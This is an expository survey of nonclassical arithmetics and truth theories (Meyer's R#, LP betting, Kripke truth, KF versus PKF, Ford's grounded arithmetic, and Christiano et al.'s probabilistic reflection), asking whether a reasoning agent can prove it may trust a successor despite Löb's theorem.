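In the 1970s, Robert Meyer developed R#, a more thoroughly studied paraconsistent arithmetic. It adds the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) to the relevant logic R. In R, A → B requires some connection between A and B, so a contradiction does not imply an unrelated sentence. R supports both modus ponens and contraction for →. Each theorem of R# is also a theorem of PA if we read → as the material conditional, so R# contains no contradictions unless PA does.

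Meyer's *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2021), written in 1976, gives a short argument that R# does not prove 0 = 1. Meyer thought it would be "recognized as correct by anyone who can count to 3". The argument uses an arithmetic in which 0 and 1 are the only numbers and 1 + 1 = 0. An equation has the value b if it is correct in this arithmetic and f if it isn't, so 0 = 1 is f. Conditionals get their values from the rules of RM3. We can then check that every axiom of R# is t or b and that every rule preserves this.

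The axiom that 0 is not the successor of any number is awkward, because in arithmetic modulo 2, 0 is the successor of 1. But the equation expressing this has the value b, so its negation is also b and the axiom still holds. The equation 0 = 1 has the value f, so R# cannot prove it. The same method with a larger modulus shows that R# cannot prove any other false equation between particular numbers. For example, 2 + 2 = 6 is true modulo 2 but false modulo 5.

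Meyer adds that R# can carry out this proof about itself, and concludes that the paper "repeals Gödel's famous second theorem". This conclusion is too strong, as Meyer partly concedes in the paper. In classical arithmetic, explosion makes "0 = 1 has no proof" equivalent to "no sentence is provable along with its negation". The two are not equivalent in R#, and the tiny model establishes only the first. It gives 0 = 0 the value b, so 0 ≠ 0 also has the value b, and the model cannot show that 0 ≠ 0 has no proof. In *Kurt Gödel and the Consistency of R##*, Meyer accepts that ruling out contradictions still takes non-constructive reasoning.

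The question about PA* has a partial answer for a different system, R#. If R# proves an equation between particular numbers, the equation is true, and the proof of this is elementary enough to carry out in PA. A parent that uses PA could therefore approve in advance every such equation that a successor proves in R#. This trust covers only equations that the parent could check by direct calculation.

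The guarantee does not extend to claims that an equation has a solution. The equation (x² − 13)(x² − 17)(x² − 221) = 0 has no whole-number solution, but it has one in every finite arithmetic of this kind, so these models cannot rule out a proof in R# that the equation has a solution.

The tiny model also shows that a soundness schema can mean very little when its conditional is material. A theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970 lets us write "A has a proof" as the claim that a certain polynomial equation has a solution. No equation is t in the model, so this claim is b or f and its negation always holds. □A ⊃ A is short for ¬□A ∨ A, so it holds for every A. An arithmetic based on LP can therefore contain the whole schema for its own proofs without proving 0 = 1. But the schema holds even when □A is b and A is f, and an agent must not rely on it in that case.

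The schema □A → A would mean more with R's stronger conditional, but adding it for every A might make R# trivial. R allows each purely logical step in the proof of Löb's theorem, so the result would be trivial if the three facts about provability also hold in R# with → as the conditional. Whether or not those facts hold, Curry's paradox rules out adding the T-schema with →.

### The theorems that R# misses

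Meyer at first hoped that R# would prove everything PA proves in the ordinary vocabulary of "not", "and", "or" and "for all". PA's axioms are all theorems of R#, so this could fail only if R# proved "A or B" and "not A" without proving B.

In *Whither relevant arithmetic?*, Friedman and Meyer (1992) found a theorem of PA that contains no negation or implication and that R# cannot prove. Slaney (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Relevant Number Theory*, explains that R# would have to prove such a sentence without its only axiom containing a negation, which says that 0 is not a successor. The complex numbers satisfy all the other axioms but violate this one, because 0 is the successor of −1.

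Even induction holds for the complex numbers. Any property the language can express belongs either to finitely many complex numbers or to all but finitely many. Suppose 0 has the property, and x + 1 has it whenever x does. Then 0, 1, 2 and so on have it, so only finitely many numbers can lack it. But if some x lacked it, so would the infinitely many numbers x − 1, x − 2 and so on. So every complex number has the property. Friedman and Meyer chose a sentence that PA proves but is false of the complex numbers, so the remaining axioms cannot imply it.

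Slaney describes what R# has in place of the missing theorems. For every sentence A in the ordinary vocabulary, PA proves A exactly when R# proves "A, or 0 ≠ 0". So whenever PA proves that an action is good, an agent that reasons in R# can prove "this action is good, or 0 ≠ 0". The agent can also prove that 0 = 0, but in some cases it still cannot conclude that the action is good.

Meyer and Slaney each found a stronger system that recovers the lost theorems. Meyer's R## adds the rule that if a property provably holds of each particular number, then it holds of all numbers. R## keeps the finite models, but it contains every truth of classical arithmetic, so no program can list its theorems and no agent could run on it. Slaney's R♮ instead adds the axiom that if 0 is a successor, then 0 = 1. A program can list the theorems of R♮, which include all of PA's. But the only finite model left has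 a single number, and every equation holds in it, so it can't be used to show that 0 = 1 is unprovable. Gödel's theorem rules out any other elementary proof of this, because such a proof would also show that PA is consistent.

Curry's paradox gives a reason to drop contraction, but doing so weakens arithmetic. R#, which has contraction, proves that a = b implies c = d exactly when the difference between a and b divides the difference between c and d, so 0 = 2 implies 0 = 4. Slaney, Meyer and Restall showed that without contraction the implication holds only if the two differences are equal, so the system can no longer double both sides of an equation inside a conditional.

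### Betting on a contradiction

In classical logic, an agent that pays 60 cents for each of two $1 tickets, one on S and one on ¬S, loses 20 cents because exactly one ticket pays out. If S can be both true and false, the result depends on how the bookmaker settles the bets.

Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, calls the amount that a ticket on a sentence pays, for a given truth value of the sentence, the pragmatic load of that value. In the reading that fits LP, a sentence that is both true and false (b) is true, so a ticket on it pays in full. If S is b, a $1 ticket on S and a $1 ticket on not-S both pay. An agent that gives S a 40% probability of being only true, 40% of being only false and 20% of being b should therefore regard 60 cents as the fair price for each ticket. There is no Dutch book against these two prices.

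Under LP, the prices of S and ¬S can add up to more than $1 without guaranteeing a loss, but they can't add up to less. An agent that sells both tickets for 40 cents each collects 80 cents and pays out at least $1, so it still loses for certain. When the prices add up to more than $1, the excess is the price of "S and not S".

Williams also considers reading the middle value as "half true", so that a ticket pays 50 cents. The two tickets then always pay $1 between them, and the agent who prices each at 60 cents is certain to lose 20 cents, as in the classical case. Williams reports Jeff Paris's general result that, once the payments are fixed, prices are safe from a Dutch book exactly when they are weighted averages of what the tickets would pay under the possible valuations.

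Safety in this sense can be a very weak requirement. Plain LP allows a valuation on which every sentence is b and every ticket pays. An agent that values every ticket at $1, including the ticket on 0 = 1, breaks even under that valuation. No set of bets makes it lose under every valuation, so it is safe from Dutch books. To rule out such agents, we have to require that ordinary arithmetical sentences are never both true and false.

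A single probability may also be too little to fix a fair price. In the classical case, an agent's probability for S determines its expected profit, because the ticket either pays or doesn't. With three truth values and more than two possible payments, the agent needs a probability for each value, and a bookmaker can then offer bets on the values themselves. Suppose the agent gives S the values t, b and f with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%, and gives ¬S the same values with probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%. It prices an ordinary ticket on either sentence at 60 cents, which LP permits. But "S is false only" and "¬S is true only" describe the same situation, and the agent prices bets on them at 40 and 50 cents. A bookmaker who buys the first bet from the agent and sells it the second makes 10 cents for certain. Bets on exact truth values are classical bets, so the agent has to obey classical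 probability when pricing them.

The agent in the 2015 draft has a more basic weakness. If it treats a proof as certainty and proves both S and ¬S, it will pay up to $2 for the two tickets. A bookmaker who follows LP returns the $2. But if S says that coolant has left a reactor, the bookmaker will probably check and pay out on only one ticket, and the agent loses $1. LP protects the agent only if the people it trades with share its view of contradictions, or if contradictions arise only in sentences, like the liar, that nobody can settle by looking. Under the draft's original rule, the agent can also pay for an action it has already proved will fail.

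### Contradictions as exceptions

An agent that reasons in LP or R# is no harder to run than one that reasons in PA. A program can check each proof, list the theorems, and stop a search that takes too long. The main drawback is that the agent can deduce less, because it loses disjunctive syllogism even for the great majority of sentences, which are not paradoxical.

Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered, try to get those inferences back by treating each sentence as consistent until a contradiction turns up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with the premises P, ¬P ∨ R, ¬R ∨ S, ¬S and S ∨ Q. The reasoner provisionally infers Q from ¬S and S ∨ Q. Later it infers R from P and ¬P ∨ R, then S from R and ¬R ∨ S. Because it now has both S and ¬S, it can no longer trust the step that led to Q and withdraws Q.

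This is close to the behaviour sought in the draft for an agent that notices its own contradictions, but the agent's conclusions are less secure than proofs in PA, which are final and which a program can recognise. A conclusion in an adaptive logic stands only if no later contradiction defeats it, and in general no program can list the conclusions that will stand, so the agent would have to act on provisional ones. It can withdraw Q from its beliefs when the contradiction appears, but that doesn't undo actions it has already taken because of Q, such as draining a reactor's coolant.

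## Logics that leave some sentences undecided

A paracomplete logic allows the liar sentence to be neither true nor false. Stephen Kleene introduced the simplest one in 1938, for reasoning about computations that might never finish. It uses the same truth tables as the Logic of Paradox (LP), but the middle value means "no value" instead of "both true and false". A sentence with the middle value holds in LP but not in Kleene's logic.

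This reverses the losses. LP keeps every classical tautology but gives up modus ponens and disjunctive syllogism. Kleene's logic keeps both rules, and explosion, but has no tautologies, because a formula has no value if none of its parts has one. Even "if L, then L" fails for the liar sentence L, since it is short for "not L, or L". This blocks Curry's paradox at its first line, C → C. (The betting results reverse too. If a ticket on a valueless sentence pays nothing, the prices of S and ¬S can safely add up to less than $1, but not to more.)

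Conditional proof and proof by contradiction also fail. In conditional proof, we derive B from the assumption A and conclude "if A, then B". We can derive L from L, but we can't conclude "if L, then L". Proof by contradiction fails because a sentence that leads to a contradiction might have no truth value, in which case its negation isn't true either. Intuitionistic logic still lets us infer the negation, so Tarski's contradiction arises there but not in Kleene's logic.

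### Truth in stages

In 1975 Saul Kripke used Kleene's logic to give a language its own truth predicate. The language is that of arithmetic plus the word "true". At the start, "true" is undefined for every sentence, so most sentences about truth lack values, while ordinary arithmetical sentences have their usual ones. At the next stage, "true" applies to the sentences that came out true and does not apply to those that came out false. This gives values to more sentences, and the process repeats.

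For example, "0 = 0" is true at the start, and "'0 = 0' is true" becomes true one stage later. Repeatedly adding "is true" produces an endless list of sentences, each getting its value one stage after the one before it. The sentence "everything on this list is true" has no value at any finite stage, so the construction has to continue past all of them, pooling the results so far. Sentences never lose or change their values, and the language has only countably many sentences, so at some stage no new ones get values. From then on, "S is true" has the same value as S, or lacks one if S does.

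The liar sentence L never gets a value. L is equivalent to "L is not true", so it can get a value only after "L is true" has one, and "L is true" can get a value only after L does. There is therefore no first stage at which L could get a value. The truth-teller, "this sentence is true", also never gets a value, for the same reason, although if we declared it true at the start, the construction would keep it true.

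The paradoxes in *Inhabiting Kripke's truth via a working paracomplete formal arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) include one due to Stephen Yablo, in which no sentence refers to itself. It is an endless list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are false. A sentence in the list could become true only if all the later ones were already false, and false only if some later one was already true. So none of them can be the first to get a value, and they all stay undecided.

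An agent with this truth predicate can express "every arithmetical sentence that my successor proves is true" in a single sentence, which an agent limited to Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot do. But it still can't prove that sentence if its successor uses the same theory. The gaps affect only sentences about truth, and sentences about provability are arithmetical. If A is arithmetical, so is the sentence L ↔ (□L → A) in the proof of Löb's theorem, and all twelve lines of the proof still hold. Kripke's construction therefore avoids Tarski's theorem but does not remove the Löbian obstacle.

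No agent could use the construction directly, either. A universal sentence becomes true only once all its infinitely many instances are true, so the set of true sentences isn't even limit computable. An agent needs a theory whose axioms and rules describe Kripke's truth, and that theory can itself be classical or nonclassical.

### The same truth in two logics

In *On the costs of nonclassical logic*, Halbach and Nicolai compare one theory of each kind. Both theories contain PA and describe truth with the same clauses. A universal sentence is true if all its instances are true, and false if at least one is false. "S is true" is true if S is true, and false if S is false.

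KF, which Solomon Feferman published in 1991, takes these clauses as axioms and reasons from them classically. PKF, which Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten published in 2006, turns them into rules of a nonclassical logic. (In Halbach and Nicolai's version, this logic leaves open whether the liar is neither true nor false or both.)

| | KF | PKF |
|---|---|---|
| Proves "L or not L" for the liar sentence L | Yes | No |
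| Lets us infer "S is true" from S, and S from "S is true", for every S | No | Yes |
| Transfinite induction for statements about truth | Below ε₀ | Below ω^ω |

The last row measures the difference in deductive power. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past the finite ones. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the whole numbers, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, ω², ω³ and eventually ω^ω. ε₀ comes after the whole series ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Transfinite induction up to an ordinal α is the principle that if a property holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then it holds of every ordinal below α. Arithmetic can express this principle by coding the ordinals as numbers.

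An ordinal below ω^ω is like a reading on a counter with a fixed number of dials, each of which can show any whole number. A move lowers one dial and may reset all the dials to its right, as high as we like. Any such countdown eventually ends. Transfinite induction lets us prove a claim for every reading of the counter. PKF can do this for claims about truth however many dials there are, but not for the much longer countdowns that ω^ω and larger ordinals describe.

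The classical theory proves induction for larger ordinals by a method Gerhard Gentzen used in the 1940s. Suppose a theory has induction up to α for every statement. To extend it to ω^α for some property, Gentzen applied this induction to a more complicated statement about an ordinal γ: "for every β, if the property holds below β, then it holds below β + ω^γ". Starting from ω, this gives induction up to ω^ω, then ω^(ω^ω), and eventually every ordinal below ε₀.

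The complicated statement is a conditional, and if the property involves truth, PKF may be unable to prove it, because the "if" part may lack a value. PKF can still use ordinary induction repeatedly, but each use only multiplies α by ω. Starting from ω, it reaches every finite power of ω, so it covers all the ordinals below ω^ω.

The loss extends to arithmetic that has nothing to do with truth. For instance, KF proves that PKF is consistent, which PKF can't prove, by Gödel's second theorem. But PKF is still stronger than PA. It proves that everything PA proves is true, and therefore that PA is consistent. It also proves Goodstein's theorem, which PA can't.

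To find the cause, Halbach and Nicolai restricted induction in both theories to statements that don't contain the word "true". They found that PKF then proves exactly the sentences that KF proves to be true, so the difference appears only when induction applies to statements about truth. The clauses for truth don't cause it. A missing rule doesn't either, since they also showed that PKF's logic is complete for the meanings it gives to its connectives.

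Halbach and Nicolai argue that induction for statements containing the word "true" is not an extra assumption about truth, because mathematicians use induction whatever the subject and don't ask for a new justification when they move from number theory to algebra. They address this argument to people who accept classical logic elsewhere and regard restricting it for the word "true" as a tiny change. They concede that it won't persuade someone who thinks unrestricted induction is wrong.

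*On the Costs of Classical Logic* (Castaldo 2021) examines the drawbacks of the classical theory, KF, instead. The best-known drawback concerns the liar sentence L, which is equivalent to "L is not true". KF proves "L or not L", so it proves that either L holds but isn't true, or L fails but is true. With an added axiom that no sentence is both true and false, KF proves both L and that L is not true. An agent that acts on these theorems would sometimes rely on a sentence that is not true by its own theory. PKF, by contrast, also proves that each of its theorems is true.

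We can make up PKF's loss by adding transfinite induction below ε₀ as a further assumption. Nicolai showed in 2018 that PKF then proves exactly the sentences that full KF proves to be true. The assumption is correct for Kripke's truth, so a designer who reasons classically could give it to an agent, though the agent couldn't have derived it from PKF's rules. I think the loss is therefore fairly modest for an agent whose designer knows what to add, and more serious for one that has to extend its own theory.

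### Whether mathematics can stay classical

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine objected to any change of logic on the grounds that the paradoxes arise only in set theory and semantics. He wrote that we should solve them there and "not lay fairer fields to waste". He also assumed that we should disturb our current theories as little as possible, and that classical logic is part of them.

Timothy Williamson has revived the argument without this conservative premise. He objects that a weaker logic loses explanations, as Beall (2019) describes in *On Williamson's new Quinean argument against nonclassical logic*. Scientific theories, especially mathematical ones, constantly use "not", "and", "or", "every" and "some". If we weaken the logic of these words because of the liar, we may lose explanations in physics or biology that have nothing to do with the liar.

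Beall replies that logic is only the minimum that all true theories share, and that each theory can add its own principles about what follows from what. Beall defends FDE, which is essentially the logic of PKF. FDE doesn't require that every sentence be true or false, or that no sentence be both. A theory that adds both requirements for its own vocabulary gets classical logic back, so arithmetic can add them and lose nothing. Beall also argues that Williamson still relies on Quine's conservatism without admitting it, because calling classical logic the status quo assumes an answer to which logic all our theories share.

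Beall is right about arithmetic on its own. PKF, for example, uses classical logic for numbers and a weaker logic only for sentences about truth. But the two requirements can't be extended to the word "true", because the liar sentence would then produce a contradiction again. Williamson's objection therefore has some force for theories that combine arithmetic with truth, and an agent that reasons about its own reasoning has to use such a theory. The difference between KF and PKF shows how much force the objection has.

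### Definitions with no value

Kripke's gaps affect only sentences about truth. Since 2024 the computer scientist Bryan Ford has been developing logics in which arithmetic can have gaps too. The motivation comes from programming, where people often write functions that call themselves without first proving that the functions will stop. Most proof assistants, the programs that check formal proofs, require this proof before they accept the definition, because a careless definition would otherwise make their logic inconsistent.

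According to Ford (2024) in *Reasoning Around Paradox with Grounded Deduction*, it seems that no logic can be fully consistent, obey excluded middle everywhere and allow any recursive definition, so we have to choose which of these to limit. Classical logic restricts definitions, paraconsistent logics accept some contradictions, and Ford's logic restricts excluded middle, so we may define L as "not L".

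Under this approach, a term has no value until we prove that it has one. Many classical rules therefore need an extra premise. For example, we must prove that p is true or false before we can argue by contradiction about p or prove "if p, then q" by assuming p. Ford calls this principle "habeas quid", loosely "have the thing", after habeas corpus.

*Have a thing?* (Bobrow, Ford and Milenković, 2025) applies the principle to numbers in a system called grounded arithmetic (GA). In GA, the equation a = a means that the term a has a numerical value, and "p or not p" means that p has a truth value. Neither is an axiom, so each instance has to be proved.

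Suppose we define f(n) as f(n) + 1. In classical arithmetic we could subtract f(n) from both sides and get 0 = 1. In GA the definition only lets us replace f(n) with f(n) + 1 in something we've already proved. To derive f(n) = f(n) + 1 we would have to start from f(n) = f(n), which is the claim that f(n) has a value. The computation of f(n) never stops, so GA doesn't prove this claim.

Even a harmless definition takes a little more work than usual, because we must prove that it always gives a value. Let d(0) be 0 and let d(n + 1) be d(n) + 2. Then d(0) has a value because 0 does. If d(n) has a value, so does d(n) + 2, and so does d(n + 1). By induction, d(n) has a value for every n, and we can then reason about d classically. Bobrow and colleagues compare such a proof to running the program in reverse, since it starts from a value and works back to the function call that produces it.

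The same premises block the paradoxes. To argue by contradiction about the liar sentence L, we'd first have to prove that L has a truth value. But L is defined as "not L", so to prove this we'd already need to know it. Curry's sentence C is defined as "if C, then 0 = 1". To prove this conditional by assuming C, we'd first have to prove that C has a truth value, which depends on whether the conditional has one. *Formalizing Paradoxes in Grounded Arithmetic using Isabelle/HOL* (Srikanth and Ford, 2026) gives machine-checked proofs that the computations for the liar and two other self-referential sentences never terminate.

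Bobrow and colleagues also used Isabelle/HOL to check a minimal version of GA, in a development of over 35,000 lines. They proved that the system is consistent and that it proves every sentence without free variables that computes to "true". The system can also express any program, and it proves that a program has a particular output exactly when the program stops with that output.

PA also has this kind of completeness. It proves every true claim that a particular program stops with a particular output, because the proof can retrace the computation. Gödel's examples of incompleteness involve claims about all numbers, such as the claim that a program never stops.

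### Universal claims that need a proof

*Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) extends the approach to such claims. In reflective grounded arithmetic, or RGA, "for every n, F(n)" is true if the system's own proof search finds a proof of F(n) with n left as a variable. It is false if the search refutes F(n) for some particular number, and otherwise it has no value. In Kripke's construction, a universal sentence is true whenever all its instances are, which no program can check in general. RGA requires a single proof instead, so a program can list every sentence that is true in RGA.

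Ford proved in Isabelle/HOL that RGA is consistent and that it proves exactly the sentences that are true in this sense. RGA also proves that addition and multiplication always give an answer, which is an advance on some earlier attempts to avoid Gödel's second theorem. Dan Willard, for example, found classical theories that prove their own consistency but can't prove that multiplication always gives an answer.

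The drawback is that a universal claim can have no value even though RGA proves every one of its instances. For example, the claim that a certain program never stops can be written as "for every n, the program is still running after n steps". For any particular n, RGA can check this by running the program for n steps. If the universal claim were true for every program that never stops, we could decide whether any given program stops by running it while searching RGA's theorems for a proof that it never does. Either the program would stop or we would find the proof. But Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide this for all programs. So for some program that never stops, RGA proves every instance, but the universal claim is not true. It can't be false either, because there is no counterexample, so it has no value.

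PA has a similar limit, since some programs never stop even though PA can't prove it. But PA still lets us reason by cases, assuming first that the program stops and then that it doesn't. RGA doesn't always allow this, because excluded middle can fail for sentences with quantifiers. It also doesn't allow conditional proof when the assumption has no value. An agent might know that an action is safe if a program stops and also safe if it never stops. In PA it could conclude that the action is safe, but in RGA it would first have to prove that the program either stops or never stops.

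Some classical reasoning survives in RGA. A double negation still cancels out, unlike in intuitionistic logic. Whenever RGA refutes a universal claim, it also provides a specific counterexample.

Bobrow and colleagues remark that even the experts who proposed earlier paracomplete logics don't seem inclined to use them for everyday reasoning. RGA is better suited to such use. In *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic*, Ford (2026) does a good deal of ordinary mathematics inside RGA, including inductions and the verification of a program that checks RGA's own proofs.

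### Gödel and Tarski in grounded arithmetic

That August 2026 paper also defines a truth predicate for the whole language of RGA, including quantifiers, as a term of RGA. The term is a program that computes the value of a coded sentence. Whenever RGA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is true in this sense, and the converse also holds.

Tarski's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it is about classical theories. Its proof applies the T-schema to the liar sentence L and then uses an argument by contradiction. In RGA, the program that evaluates L runs forever, so neither "L is true" nor the biconditional between L and "L is true" has a value, and RGA doesn't prove the biconditional. Given a proof of a sentence, RGA can prove that the sentence is true, but it doesn't prove every instance of the T-schema.

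Gödel's first theorem is compatible with RGA for a different reason. A theory is usually called complete if it proves or refutes every sentence. RGA isn't complete in this sense, and Turing's result shows that no consistent system of this kind could be. RGA is complete only in the sense that it proves everything that is true by its own definition of truth, under which the truth of a universal claim depends on a proof.

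Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to "G has no proof". In a classical theory, G is true but unprovable. In RGA, G has no truth value, because if it were true it would have a proof and so be false, and if it were false it would have a proof and so be true. RGA doesn't prove anything about G that PA can't, but unlike the classical account, it doesn't count G as true.

A similar gap blocks the proof of Löb's theorem. The proof uses a sentence L equivalent to □L → A, where □ now means provability in RGA. Suppose RGA doesn't prove A. If L were true, RGA would prove it, so □L would be true and A would have to be true and provable too. If L were false, □L would be true, so RGA would prove a falsehood. So L has no value, and the proof fails at its second line, L → (□L → A), because this conditional has no value either.

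Ford (2026), in *Idealizing Useful Fictions in Omega Grounded Arithmetic*, examines the effect of restoring some of the missing excluded middle. Omega grounded arithmetic (OGA) adds one rule to RGA, under which a universal claim counts as having a definite answer if the system can certify that every instance of it has one. OGA can therefore reason by cases about whether a program ever stops, even when nobody can find out which case holds.

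With this rule, incompleteness returns in something like its familiar form. A program can still list OGA's theorems, but no program can list its truths. Gödel's sentence now has a value, although OGA can neither prove nor refute it. Ford calls such sentences "fictions" and proves that we can add any finite number of the true ones as axioms without creating a contradiction. Each comes with a computable record of what adopting it commits us to. This is a useful safeguard, though someone still has to choose which ones to adopt.

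Set theory loses more than arithmetic does because it relies much more on infinite totalities. In *Fact and Fiction in Grounded Set Theory*, Ford (2026) calls a set decided if a computation always settles whether something belongs to it. Combining two decided sets, or taking everything outside one, gives another decided set, but the classical axioms that collect objects into new sets fail in general. For example, the programs that stop within n steps form a decided set for each n, but collecting these sets for all n gives the set of programs that ever stop, which isn't decided. In OGA the collecting axioms hold, but OGA can neither prove nor refute the answers to some of the membership questions they create.

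### Whether a grounded agent can trust its successor

Since the usual proof of Löb's theorem fails in RGA, an agent that reasons in RGA might seem able to approve a successor that does the same. It would need to prove, for every number n and every action a, that if n codes a proof in RGA that a is good, then a is good. The "if" part always has a value, since checking a single proof always finishes, so the restriction on conditional proof doesn't block the proof.

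But this claim, like the soundness schema for PA, implies consistency. Grounded arithmetic keeps the principle of explosion, so an inconsistent RGA would prove that an action is good even after proving that it isn't. An agent that could approve its successor this way could therefore also prove, as a single universal sentence, that RGA is consistent.

The August results do establish that RGA is consistent, but Ford proved them in Isabelle/HOL, which is classical. That gives the designer a reason to trust RGA without giving the agent a proof of its own. In November 2026 Ford returned to the question in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems in Grounded Arithmetic*. According to Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, Ford derives the universal consistency sentence by adding a new inference rule, called adoption. The result is a strictly stronger system, RGA⁺. (Artemov contrasts this with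 selector proofs, which add no new theorems to PA.)

If the sentence is about RGA, an agent that uses RGA⁺ can prove that a successor using RGA won't contradict itself. This is like the ladder of classical theories, where each theory can prove that the one below it is consistent. For the agent to prove the same about a successor that also uses RGA⁺, RGA⁺ would have to prove the corresponding sentence about itself, and Artemov doesn't say whether it can. Even that might not be enough for the agent to trust its successor, because a consistent successor can still be wrong about which actions are good.

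## Giving sentences about one's own beliefs a probability

Kripke's construction leaves the liar sentence without a truth value. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a different compromise in their draft paper *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Their agent keeps classical logic and gives every sentence a probability, including sentences about its own probabilities. It knows these probabilities almost, but not quite, exactly.

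The draft came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. In an excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, the draft's four authors object that languages like Kripke's have no predicate to test whether a sentence is undefined, and that many useful sentences about self-reference become undefined along with the liar sentence. They expected to lose little by using probabilities, since most meaningful claims are uncertain anyway.

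### Knowing one's probabilities almost exactly

Take a theory T, such as Peano arithmetic (PA) with fractions and real numbers, and add a symbol Prob that the agent uses to talk about its own probabilities. P(A) is the probability that the agent actually gives the sentence A. The assignment P is coherent if it meets two conditions:

- P(A) = 1 whenever T proves A.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever T proves that A and B are not both true.

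Equivalently, we can spread a total weight of 1 over the models of T, which are the structures where its axioms hold, and let P(A) be the weight of the models where A is true. A coherent agent is therefore like someone who knows T but is unsure which of its models is the real one.

Coherence doesn't connect Prob with P, so a coherent agent could give A probability 1 and still be certain that Prob(A) = 0. Ideally, whenever P(A) = r, the agent would be certain that Prob(A) = r. But no coherent agent can always meet this ideal, because the diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that is equivalent to "Prob(G) < 1". If P(G) were 1, the agent would be certain that Prob(G) = 1, so it would have to give G probability 0. If P(G) were less than 1, the agent would be certain that Prob(G) < 1, so it would have to give G probability 1.

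Christiano and his co-authors therefore asked for slightly less. Under their outer reflection principle, if P(A) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, then the agent is certain that Prob(A) does:

if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < Prob(A) < b) = 1.

The post that announced the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, applies this to the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Call this sentence W, which is equivalent to "Prob(W) < 0.3". If P(W) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain that Prob(W) is above 0.3, so P(W) would have to be 0. If P(W) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain of that, so P(W) would have to be 1. P(W) is therefore exactly 0.3. The same argument works for any other threshold between 0 and 1.

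Giving W a probability of exactly 0.3 causes no contradiction, because outer reflection covers only strict inequalities. The agent gives 30% probability to "Prob(W) is below 0.3" and 70% to "Prob(W) is 0.3 or more". It is also certain that Prob(W) lies within 0.0001 of 0.3, or within any other margin we name. If Prob(W) is below 0.3 but above 0.29, 0.299, 0.2999 and so on, it falls short of 0.3 by less than every ordinary fraction. This happens in some models of T that contain infinitely large numbers, and the agent can't rule these models out.

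The agent is wrong about its own probability for the sentence G. If P(G) were less than 1, outer reflection would make the agent certain of G, so P(G) must be 1. The agent is then certain that Prob(G) is less than 1, although it is actually 1. It is also certain that Prob(G) is less than 1 − 1/n for some whole number n, but for each particular n, outer reflection makes it certain that Prob(G) is greater than 1 − 1/n.

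The agent's certainties are therefore omega-inconsistent. It is certain that some number has a property, but also certain that 0 lacks it, that 1 lacks it, and so on for every particular number. In 1964 Haim Gaifman proposed a condition that rules this out by requiring the probability that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one number from 0 to n has it. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, points out that the 2013 construction fails this condition badly. The failure also affects decisions, since such an agent can be certain that it will press a button some day, yet never press it.

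### Why such an assignment exists

For each coherent assignment P, let f(P) be the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every sentence of the form "a < Prob(A) < b" for which a < P(A) < b. The assignment P satisfies outer reflection exactly when P belongs to f(P).

An infinite-dimensional version of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some P does. The theorem applies because the following conditions hold:

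- The coherent assignments form a compact, convex set. In particular, averages and limits of coherent assignments are coherent.
- f(P) is never empty. If we take the ordinary numbers and let Prob stand for P, every sentence on the list is true. The assignment that gives 1 to whatever is true in this structure, and 0 to everything else, therefore belongs to f(P).
- f(P) is convex, since averaging two assignments that are certain of the list gives another one that is.
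- f has a closed graph. Suppose P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on approach P, and each Qₙ in f(Pₙ) approaches Q in the same way. If P(A) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pₙ(A) from some point on. From there on, Qₙ is certain that Prob(A) lies between a and b, so Q is certain of it too.

The exact principle fails the last condition. Suppose successive assignments give W probabilities of 0.29, 0.299, 0.2999 and so on. The principle would require certainty that Prob(W) is below 0.3 for each of these values, but at their limit, 0.3, it would require certainty that Prob(W) is not below 0.3.

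The agent can also be certain that its probabilities are coherent. The proof still works if we add the axiom "Prob is coherent with respect to the original T" to T, because the axiom is true when Prob stands for a coherent P.

### What the agent can't believe about its own reflection

Outer reflection is a fact about the agent, stated from outside. The inner reflection principle is a similar claim stated in the agent's own language: for every sentence A and all fractions a and b, if a < Prob(A) < b, then Prob(a < Prob(A) < b) = 1. An agent would need something like this to believe that it knows its own probabilities, or that a successor with the same design will know its own.

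However, if P is coherent and satisfies outer reflection, it gives probability 0 to the claim that Prob is coherent and satisfies inner reflection. The sentence G is enough to prove this:

1. P(G) = 1, so the agent is certain that Prob(G) < 1.
2. Suppose that Prob is coherent, that inner reflection holds, and that Prob(G) < 1. By inner reflection, Prob gives probability 1 to "Prob(G) < 1". This sentence is equivalent to G, so by coherence Prob(G) is 1, which is a contradiction.
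3. T can carry out the reasoning in step 2. It therefore proves that if Prob is coherent and inner reflection holds, then Prob(G) is not less than 1. The agent is certain that Prob(G) is less than 1, so it gives the combination probability 0.

An agent that is certain of its own coherence must be certain that inner reflection fails. It cannot start with a small probability for inner reflection and raise it as evidence comes in, because it has to start at 0, and conditioning on evidence never raises a probability of 0.

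A weaker version does hold for each sentence separately. For any sentence A and any small margin ε, the agent is certain that if a < Prob(A) < b, then Prob gives "a − ε < Prob(A) < b + ε" a probability above 1 − ε. If the real P(A) lies within the wider interval, two uses of outer reflection give the conclusion. If it doesn't, the agent is certain that Prob(A) isn't between a and b, so the conditional holds trivially. But because the Gaifman condition fails, the agent can be certain of every instance without being certain of the general principle.

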